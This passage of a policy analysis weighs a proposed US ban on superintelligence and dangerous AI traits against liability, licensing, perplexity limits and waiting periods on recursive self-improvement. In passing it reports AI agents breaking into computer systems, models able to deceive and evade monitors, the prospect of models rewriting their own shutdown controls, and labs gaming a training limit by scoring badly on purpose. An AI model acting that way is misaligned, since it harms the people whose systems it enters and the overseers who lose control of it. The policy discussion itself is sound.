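| 42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272(a) | Building or using a nuclear reactor without a license | Willfulness | Usually up to 10 years |

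The minimum sentence for unlawfully developing an atomic weapon is five years longer than the bill's maximum. That maximum matches the one for helping terrorist groups or governments that sponsor terrorism. The law against giving that help also allows a life sentence for developing a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

If anything, then, the sponsors' comparison makes their prison terms sound harsher than they are. It is more misleading about the state of mind required, because none of the nuclear laws in the table allows a conviction for recklessness alone. Having to prove knowledge makes little difference to prosecutors in a nuclear case, since hardly anyone builds a bomb without knowing it. But an AI developer may well produce a dangerous ability by accident. This is a good argument for a lower standard of guilt, and also for a shorter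 sentence when the developer was only reckless.

For a company that trained a large model during the pause, the unlicensed reactor offense is a closer comparison than the atomic weapon offense. It carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the defendant meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The nuclear laws also have no corporate death penalty. Section 2272 sets a fine of up to $2 million for making an atomic weapon.

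## Should the law ban AI for what it could do, before it does harm?

The trait ban is a capability-based rule, which applies because of what a system can do, whether or not it has done harm. A harm-based rule, such as liability for damage, applies only after somebody gets hurt. Under the trait ban, prosecutors could convict someone without showing that a model had hurt anybody. This is the objection in Schlangen's headline, and it would stand even if the sponsors cleared up every ambiguity in their wording.

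American law punishes some dangerous conduct before it causes harm and other conduct only afterward. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, while a company that sells a badly designed ladder is unlikely to be held liable until a customer falls off it. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three points at which the state can step in. It can prevent an act, for example by refusing to let a company run a nuclear power plant. It can punish the act itself, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers before any fire has occurred. Or it can act only after harm occurs, such as when the hotel has a fire.

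The bill would do the first with its charters and the second with its trait ban. Few people object to requiring sprinklers in hotels, so Reason needs an argument that AI is different.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that governments should normally wait for harm before acting, an approach he calls "permissionless innovation". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the "precautionary principle", a "mother, may I" approach under which inventors need approval first. He argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that precaution leaves people with fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth.

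Reason's writers often quote Thierer and largely share his view of AI. In *Is AI Going To Wipe Out Humanity?*, Greenhut (2026) finds it unclear how AI agents would cause doomsday. When an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction above 10%, Greenhut wondered how anyone had calculated the odds.

The harm done by caution is harder to see than the harm done by accidents. A patient harmed by a bad AI diagnosis can sue and may end up on the news, but when a patient dies because a better diagnostic system never reached the market, nobody knows what that patient missed. *AI Relies on Data Centers*, Reason's March article on Sanders' proposed data center moratorium, says he "fails to consider the tremendous costs of the stagnation he proposes".

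Greenhut also opposes regulating AI because he doubts that officials could control it. He says legislatures struggle to modernize the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and AI systems are a mystery even to the people who make them. Sanders agrees that AI is hard to understand and control, but he sees that as a reason not to build it. In an August letter to AI companies, his office complained of "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control".

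Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, Gillespie (2026) recalls Mark Zuckerberg saying in 2018 that a company the size of Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a new competitor might not.

The last argument is that existing law already deals with real damage. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and read nonpublic files, the company apologized and published its findings, and the Australian police investigated whether it had broken the law. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. In *Don't Blame AI Labs for What Hackers Do With Their Tools*, Akintola (2026) cites such cases as evidence that AI companies "have been held accountable". That is generous, since an apology,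 an investigation and an undecided lawsuit don't amount to a judgment against anyone. But they do show that existing law lets police investigate AI companies and others sue them.

According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. So even Thierer would accept some rules that apply before harm, and the disagreement is about what counts as a threat.

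### The case for acting first

Harm-based law depends on people being able to repair the damage and learn from it. A careless driver pays the victim's hospital bills, and other drivers take a little more care. But if AI helped someone make the biological weapon the sponsors fear, no court could compensate the tens of millions of people it killed. If a superintelligence disempowered humanity, people could not try again with better rules.

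Some people who build AI find this persuasive. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who expects catastrophe on the present course, thought a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Both know the technology well and have no obvious reason to want their employers' main project banned. But in these short statements neither gave an argument for how likely a catastrophe is, and only a few employees endorsed the bill.

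A much larger group asked for something well short of a ban. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers, who included senior executives, wanted the government's help in building the tools for a slowdown. It would be wrong to count them all as supporters of a ban, because people can want the ability to slow AI development without wanting to stop it.

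Outside the AI companies, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, said that "experts want to ban it" (Fortune, 2025). Some do, but Marcus, another expert, opposes a permanent ban. The statement is milder than the bill in that it describes how the prohibition could end.

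Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said that "the risk from present models is low" but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. His figure is an informed guess, and Greenhut is right that nobody can calculate it the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. Still, most people would not board a plane if one of its engineers guessed that the flight had the same chance of killing everyone aboard.

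Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, told Common Dreams that people who believe this carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit will do little to stop them. A lab that stops alone gives up its profits and, by its own reckoning, leaves the danger about the same. A rule that stopped every lab at once would remove the excuse that others would continue anyway, at least among the labs it could reach.

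People can imagine a way for almost any invention to end the world, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a ban. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thierer's warning about policy driven "by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The sponsors need evidence that this scenario is more than imaginable. The break-ins and the faster pace of research provide some, but a break-in at Hugging Face is far less serious than the overthrow of humanity.

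### Who knows more about the danger?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* the next year, offers a way to make the dispute more precise. It treats liability and regulation as two tools for reducing accidents and names four things that determine which works better: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

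In the 2003 work, Shavell illustrates the first with an exposed electrical wire. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on it, they do better to penalize injuries than exposed wires, because the owner can then use what he knows about the place to decide how careful to be. But if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers don't, the threat of lawsuits won't change their behavior. The state should ban the insecticide or tell them about the danger.

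AI systems now in use are mostly like the wire. A lab has the test results, logs and customer complaints, and it decides what outsiders see, as METR found at Anthropic. A hospital that buys an AI system will notice its mistakes long before a federal department does, and both facts favor liability.

Weapons are an exception, because the government is better placed than a lab to set rules in advance. It has classified knowledge of how nuclear and biological weapons work, and its intelligence agencies know something about who is trying to get them. A lab may not realize that its model's answer gives someone the last information they need to build such a weapon.

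Nobody has much useful knowledge about superintelligence. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) argues that this is a reason to keep politicians out, since Congress is unlikely to see the way forward if the best technologists can't. But Shavell's factor is how much companies know about the risk compared with officials. Liability has an advantage when companies know more, and loses it when they are guessing too. Liability and regulation are therefore close to tied on this factor for superintelligence, though a regulator that saw incidents at every lab might eventually know more than any single lab.

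### Could an AI company pay for the damage?

If a company worth $1 trillion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a safety measure would eliminate the risk for $30 billion. Society would gain $70 billion on average, but the company would have no financial reason to buy the measure, because it would spend $30 billion to save itself $10 billion. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", even though it is one of the richest in the world. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that such parties take too little care and also do too many risky things.

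The size of the possible harm makes all the difference, as the table shows for the same company and the same 1% chance.

| Harm if the project goes wrong | Expected harm | Expected liability | Share of the risk the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | All |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | All |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | One tenth |
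| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | One hundredth |

All known harms from the 2026 incidents belong above the first row. A large lab has good reason to be careful about damage like that, because it would have to pay for all of it. A catastrophe caused by a superintelligence belongs in the last row or below it. The ability to pay therefore favors liability for the big labs' current systems and strongly favors acting before harm occurs for superintelligence.

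Liability deters startups least, because a company can't lose more than it's worth. If a $20 million startup's model helps criminals steal $2 billion, the loss is a hundred times the company's value, as it was for the trillion-dollar lab. Libertarians who worry that regulation crushes startups should find this awkward.

One way to close the gap is to punish the act instead of the harm. Suppose the trillion-dollar company expects to make $40 billion from its risky project. For liability to deter it, the company would need assets of at least $4 trillion, since 1% of that is $40 billion. But if the state charged it $100 billion for going ahead, whether or not anything went wrong, $40 billion in assets would be enough. Shavell works through a smaller case with the same structure in the 2003 book chapter, and adds that fines should come before imprisonment because they cost society less. In this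 example, a fine alone would deter the company.

A fine of that size might also stop projects that ought to go ahead. If customers would get $200 billion of benefit beyond what they paid, the project would be worth $240 billion in total, far more than the expected harm. But the company would cancel it, because its own share is only $40 billion. A ban would also stop the project. This example puts numbers on the libertarians' argument about unseen losses. Showing that a company pays too little for its risks is therefore not enough to justify forbidding it from taking them.

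The sponsors have the stronger argument when the potential harm is mass deaths, because fines can't deter enough. US agencies value each life saved at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. By that measure, a 1% chance of killing ten million people is an expected harm of $1.3 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. A fine of that size for taking the risk would bankrupt the company before it had paid in full, so the remaining options are prevention and prison.

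But this argument depends on the 1% chance of disaster. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected harm of a $10 trillion disaster would be $10 million, a small sum for a large lab. The company would still face only a tenth of that, but hardly anyone would think the difference justified a federal department. When Reason's writers call the danger speculative, they are disputing the 1%, the only number in the example that nobody knows how to measure.

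Compulsory insurance is a possible compromise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an insurer would charge a riskier company higher premiums, so the company would pay for its expected losses gradually and in advance. This could work well for the startup, but insurance couldn't cover the losses in the bottom rows of the table, because no insurer has $10 trillion either.

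### Could the company escape a lawsuit?

The hacking Akintola describes shows how hard it can be to make the right person pay for harm done with AI. One attacker used both DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Code against South Korean banks. The banks would probably struggle to find the attacker, let alone collect damages, and it isn't clear how much of the harm either developer caused.

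If victims hold the responsible company liable only one time in four, courts can restore the deterrent by awarding four times the damage in the case that succeeds, as Shavell shows. But the larger award is also more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

Negligence law leaves another gap, because it makes a company pay only if it was careless. Courts are fairly good at judging how carefully someone did something, but much worse at judging whether they should have done it at all, or how much. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to fit into the negligence standard. A lab that ran all the usual tests before building a very dangerous model might owe nothing for the harm the model caused. Strict liability would make the lab pay however careful it had been, but American courts mostly reserve it for especially dangerous activities like blasting. Akintola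 accepts that labs should answer for negligence but otherwise wants people to blame the hackers. Anyone who expects to control AI's dangers through lawsuits alone should probably want labs to be liable for more than negligence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sympathetic to keeping the government's role small, finds liability "reasonably well suited" to many of the harms AI products might cause but weakest for governing the development of frontier models. Liability fits the research trait poorly, for example, because there is no victim when a model speeds up AI research inside a lab. If a model two generations later does something terrible five years on, a court will look at whoever built and released that later model.

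Liability works unevenly for current AI systems. It works when an airline's booking assistant misquotes a fare or a lab's own agents break into another company, but it works badly when someone anonymously misuses an open-weight model. For superintelligence it hardly works at all, because the courts might not survive the harm.

### What would it cost to enforce?

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that waiting for harm has a built-in advantage because courts spend nothing on the vast majority of companies, which never hurt anyone, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. When victims do sue, though, Shavell puts the legal and other costs at a dollar or more, on average, for every dollar a victim receives.

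That advantage is large for today's AI, which includes thousands of models and far more products. A ban on possession would be especially costly to enforce, because copies of open-weight models sit on private hard drives all over the country. The advantage is smaller for frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train them, and they do it in enormous buildings. If the chance of a $10 trillion disaster were 1% a year, a regulator costing $5 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut that chance by a twentieth.

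Shavell's four factors leave out the possibility that the regulator itself is dangerous. In *Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide*, Akintola (2026) accuses the Trump administration of blocking frontier models by "arbitrary, secretive judgment calls" after Anthropic objected to how the government was using its technology. In an earlier article, *AI Executives Want International Regulation. They Could Just Slow Down Themselves*, Akintola (2026) doubted that any federal agency could be neutral in the current political climate. The proposed cabinet department would outlast any one president, so its sponsors could not count on it always being run under a president they like.

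This risk of abuse is perhaps the best reason to keep the government away from ordinary AI products, where a vindictive official could easily do more damage than the product would. It is a weaker reason if the alternative is a real chance of extinction. Even then, letting a government decide who may build the world's most powerful technology is a serious concern.

### Germs, machine guns and medicines

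Congress has often banned things for what they can do, and the sponsors can cite weapons bans as precedent. A 1989 federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, even if nobody ever releases it. But the law allows peaceful purposes such as research, so a vaccine laboratory can keep anthrax. The trait ban, as Reason describes it, has no such exemption.

The law on smallpox is closer to the bill. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly possesses the virus without the health secretary's authority has faced at least 25 years in prison, whatever their purpose. That is reasonable because an escape could kill millions, the virus copies itself, and almost nobody has an innocent need for it. Superintelligence might also be able to kill millions and copy itself, but today's chatbots are far less capable of either, and hundreds of millions of people have an innocent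 use for them. A laboratory can also identify a virus by reading its genes, whereas evaluators can argue for months about what a model can do.

Machine guns are easier to define in law. Federal law defines one mainly as a gun that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and since 1986 it has barred civilians from owning newly made ones. An owner who breaks this law can go to prison without having hurt anyone. Yet even this mechanical test led to years of argument over bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to fire it very quickly. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they don't turn a rifle into a machine gun. The justices could disagree at least as easily about the meaning of "automate".

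The gun law also places a fairly small burden on lawful users. A hunter or target shooter can buy an ordinary rifle, and Congress let people keep machine guns they had lawfully registered before the ban. But a programmer who lost access to frontier models might have no close substitute, since coding and hacking take much the same skill.

Drug regulation comes closest to the charter system, since a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 2023, senators and witnesses at a Senate hearing offered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for an AI agency, which provoked Mangu-Ward's article. Some Trump officials also wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

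Both sides can draw on the history of drug approval. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. It required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it in the United States. Her refusal supports the case for acting before harm. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, and nobody can identify the patients who went without drugs because of the law.

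The comparison between drugs and AI fails in two ways. A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, and a trial can measure whether patients with that disease get better. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, many of which its developer never thought of, so no trial could cover them all. Drug companies may also invent, possess and carefully test a substance before they have approval to sell it, but the trait ban would forbid an AI company from developing the model it needed to test.

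*Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), a case about videocassette recorders, is the more favorable precedent for Reason on technology with many uses. Film companies wanted Sony to pay because customers used its recorders to copy films illegally. The Supreme Court refused because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. A frontier model has many more lawful uses than a recorder did. But the worst a customer could do with a recorder was cost a studio money, and the justices didn't have to consider a machine that could help someone make a nerve agent.

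### Between today's systems and superintelligence

Thierer's test and Shavell's lead to opposite conclusions about AI hacking and superintelligence. AI hacking in 2026 fits the description of a concrete, near-term threat quite well, because it has already happened, but a large company could usually pay for that kind of harm. Superintelligence is a less concrete threat, but liability would be nearly useless against it. A government that acted before harm occurred only on dangers it could already see would therefore be strictest about those it could most safely leave to the courts.

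The law can use both regulation before harm occurs and liability afterward. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the same combination for AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of AI development depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, rules about how to build AI could preserve many of the benefits that a ban would give up. He has a stake in this argument because his company wants to keep building AI.

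Shavell's factors favor liability for most AI systems now in use, but they favor rules set in advance for AI help with weapons and perhaps for models that strangers can copy and misuse. They also favor prevention for superintelligence, if one thinks the chance of disaster is more than minuscule. The trait ban applies prevention to systems for which the factors mostly favor liability.

The sponsors would say the law has to forbid some earlier step because nobody can prevent superintelligence after it exists. Shavell considers a similar choice with guns: to prevent shootings, the state could punish everyone who carries a gun or only those who brandish one. If the state can't tell which carriers are dangerous, he suggests, it may do better to wait for the brandishing. Having a model that can tell a convincing lie or speed up an experiment is like carrying a gun. A lab that told its models to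 build their own successors, with nobody checking the results, would be like someone brandishing one.

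## Could a narrower ban leave today's AI legal?

A law could punish labs that let their models build their own successors unchecked, without punishing anyone for merely having a capable model. Members of Congress, AI companies and critics of the bill have proposed several rules that come closer to this than the trait ban does. A rule has to meet Reason's objection by leaving the models on sale in 2026 legal, and meet the sponsors' concern by stopping a dangerous system in time. These aims conflict because a rule that applies later spares more harmless systems but leaves less time to act.

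### A stricter definition

The statement that Hinton, Bengio and others signed in October 2025 was about AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" means the AI must outperform the best specialist, not just the average adult, and "essentially all" leaves less room than "most" to argue about how to list the tasks. No model on sale in 2026 meets this definition, since people are still better at some important work, such as judging which research proposals are promising.

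But a ban that used this definition might come too late. An AI could be better than anyone at hacking and AI research and still be legal because it was a mediocre lawyer. The models that helped to build it would be legal too. Prosecutors could charge a lab with attempting to build a superintelligence, but they would have to prove intent. That would be easier if the lab had advertised superintelligence as its goal than if it had marketed the same model as an office assistant.

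Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, define superintelligence differently in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938). Their definition covers AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. S. 2938 requires all three abilities, while one trait is enough for a ban under the Sanders bill. Sanders and Casar seem to have borrowed from S. 2938, since their September summary has the same phrase about matching or exceeding human cognitive performance.

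The smallest possible repair to the trait ban would be to change "any one" of the six traits to "all." Requiring two would still ban the leading agents of 2026, which can both hack and deceive. Requiring all six would probably leave those agents legal, because nobody has publicly shown one resisting a determined attempt to shut it down. But it would also legalize an AI that could design a pandemic virus, as long as it always switched off when told to. Help with weapons is dangerous without any of the other traits, so it would need its own rule.

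### A pause without a permanent ban

Gary Marcus opposes the permanent ban, but he can see a case for a temporary pause and has long wanted a federal AI agency. Congress could come close to his position by deleting both bans from S. 5493 and keeping the pause, the department and the charters. Under that version, it would not be a crime to have a model that can hack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former Republican campaign strategist, wanted something more measured than the bill. He might also find this version easier to support.

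A pause of this kind would leave existing models on sale, but it might miss many new ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that people tend to overestimate how much computation goes into the company's models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier.

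A pause at 10^26 operations, the threshold in S. 2938, would therefore have allowed most of those models. The Sanders bill's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them, though it's unclear from McCandlish's "far fewer" how many. The labs could also use their existing models to help find more efficient training methods during the pause, then train a much stronger model as soon as it ended.

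S. 2938 would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for companies that broke the rules. The bill has no pause, so a company that cooperated could keep its models on sale. The department would then have about a year to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Hawley and Blumenthal would find out what the systems can do before deciding what to ban, while Sanders and Casar chose the reverse order.

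The bill's weakness is that its strongest sanction, a ban on deploying a system whose developer has not complied, applies only at deployment. A lab can use a model for months before deploying it to the public. 机器之心 noticed three unreleased models, from August, September and November, on charts that Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. Testers who waited for its release would be examining a system that might already have helped build the next one.

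### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token in a huge body of writing. Its score depends on the probability, p, that it gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

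A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Models with lower perplexity have generally been better at reasoning, mathematics and hacking.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. A first limit at the level of the best existing models would not affect any current model, and unlike a rule about release, it would cover models that labs haven't released. It would also deal with efficient training better than a computing threshold does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity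 was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that using the measure as a limit had three drawbacks. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers. Four OpenAI models show how much this omission can matter.

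| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

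Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could cheat by changing how it trained a model so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, because it would get every word containing a Z wrong, but it might be just as good at hacking.

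The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore make models less safe.

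Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including advances made after pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either, since some text is unpredictable. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version in which labs would train nothing with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow down. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is close to the bill's research trait, but Kaplan would measure it rather than make it a crime.

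Both companies were discussing voluntary limits for labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Congress could make a perplexity limit law, but every lab would then have a much stronger reason to score badly on purpose.

### What would a ban on RSI say?

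Casar has not detailed what his "skinny bill" would contain. His remark on *Machine Gods* about waiting for "better control" suggests a temporary limit, which is milder than his post on X. But the bill he offered as a model bans superintelligence forever.

Ro Khanna came closest to offering a fuller proposal. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his planned Human Control Over AI Act would temporarily ban recursive self-improvement and models that, "on their own", rewrite their main goals or the systems that confine them and switch them off. Labs could resume such work once the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report to the agency. Employees who deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties only if they did so knowingly.

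Khanna's ban applies to what a system does, so a model that could rewrite its own shutdown controls would be legal if it never did. That answers most of Reason's complaint. But his bill as a whole is broad, with licenses, compulsory insurance and rules for chips, and much depends on the meaning of "on their own".

Congress could also put the rule on the developer. A short clause might read:

> No developer may knowingly use AI to build a more capable AI system unless a person sets the goals of the research and approves each training run.

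The clause describes recursive self-improvement without using the term. It requires proof of both an act and knowledge, and it does not cover customers, investors or a hobbyist with a model on a home computer. The regulator would define "more capable" with a fixed set of tests. Labs could keep using 2026 models as they do now because, according to METR, AI still needed people to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

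The weakness of this rule is that an employee could approve fifty training runs in a morning without understanding any of them. A lab in which AI did 99% of the research would still comply. Requiring written reasons for each approval would help a little, but the employee could have a model write them.

A second version would limit how much AI research and development AI itself does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share. The share left to people limits how much AI can speed up the research. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, even an infinitely fast AI can make the research only ten times as fast. Congress could therefore set a minimum human share based on how much acceleration it would tolerate. To keep research below three times the old pace, people would have to do at least a third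 of the work.

But work is hard to count. If the regulator counted lines of code, the leading labs might break the rule immediately. If it counted important decisions, they would probably comply, but people would argue about which decisions were important. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the work left for people. If a model found a method that made half the usual experiments unnecessary, people would have less to do and the research could go more than three times as fast.

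A third version would depend on the results:

> If independent evaluators find that a developer's models are improving more than three times as fast as in 2024–25, the developer must stop using AI in its research until the regulator lets it resume.

METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with an upper limit of 2.8, so a threshold of three would probably leave the company's current research legal. With a threshold of two, the research's legality would be nearly a matter of luck. This clause also deals with the complaint about recklessness, because the crime would be continuing after an order to stop, not just crossing the threshold. An executive who had received that order could hardly claim that the law was vague.

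But evaluators can only measure progress after it has happened. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In the idealized loop, where the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fourth and fifth generations would together take less than eleven weeks. Evaluators who worked at the lab permanently could be quicker, but they would still need several models to establish a trend, and one of those might be dangerous. A lab might also exceed the limit because it had bought a lot of chips, not because of RSI.

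### A waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, prefers a slowdown to a pause, which he rejects as "both infeasible and undesirable". His five principles for a federal law include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

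The waiting period would leave every model on sale legal. It would have little effect while new generations take many months, and the most effect if they began to arrive quickly. In the idealized loop, the eighth generation would take about three days to build, so a 14-day wait would give people about 17 days between models, and a 90-day wait would give them about three months. Unlike a ban on full automation or a limit on AI's share of the work, a waiting period sets a minimum length for each generation.

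Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks, while six 90-day waits would add almost eighteen months. That is long enough for evaluators to do serious work, though perhaps not for Congress to respond to what they find.

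The delay would be shorter than these sums suggest, because a lab could continue its research with the previous model during the wait. The rule must also specify what happens if the evaluators find something frightening on day 80. Unless someone has the power to extend the wait, the lab can start using the model ten days later.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently did not think Amodei had given up much, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

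The most workable narrow law would probably combine human approval of training runs with a 90-day wait that an evaluator could extend. It would leave the models of 2026 legal and give people time to notice that recursive self-improvement was speeding up. But it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face or any of the other incidents that Sanders's office cited in September, because none of them involved an AI building its successor. If a bill covered only recursive self-improvement, its sponsors would have to address hacking and weapons separately.

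### Would China carry on?

Any American ban, narrow or broad, faces the objection that Chinese labs would ignore it. When the bill was announced, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned that it would sacrifice American competitiveness and medical and scientific progress. Amodei is more concerned about security and says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. If American labs were nine months ahead and, delays aside, Chinese labs moved at the same speed, it would take three 90-day delays to use up the American lead, whereas a permanent ban would eventually use up any lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China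 down. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

The sponsors respond by proposing arms control, with a worldwide ban backed by allies and export controls. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested something similar, "a global coordination mechanism" for AI loosely modeled on the agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In a passage that CFR quotes, the company said that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree.

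The best-known of those missile agreements is partly encouraging. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of missiles, even though they distrusted each other. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, while inspectors from each side watched the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many of the missiles as it liked.

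Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, but RSI happens inside data centers, on chips that may be used to serve customers the rest of the time. Inspectors could see the building and its electricity bill and still not know whether AI was designing its successor there. A pause on large training runs is easier to check from outside. To enforce a limit on the rate of progress, inspectors would need a rival's secret test results. The clauses that best answer Reason's criticism are therefore among the hardest to put in a treaty.

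Trump has rejected international control of AI and describes superintelligence as a race that America is winning. But Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to putting independent evaluators inside the labs. A hotline is still far short of a ban. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 but did not agree to ban ground-launched intermediate-range missiles until 1987.

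### Prospects in Congress

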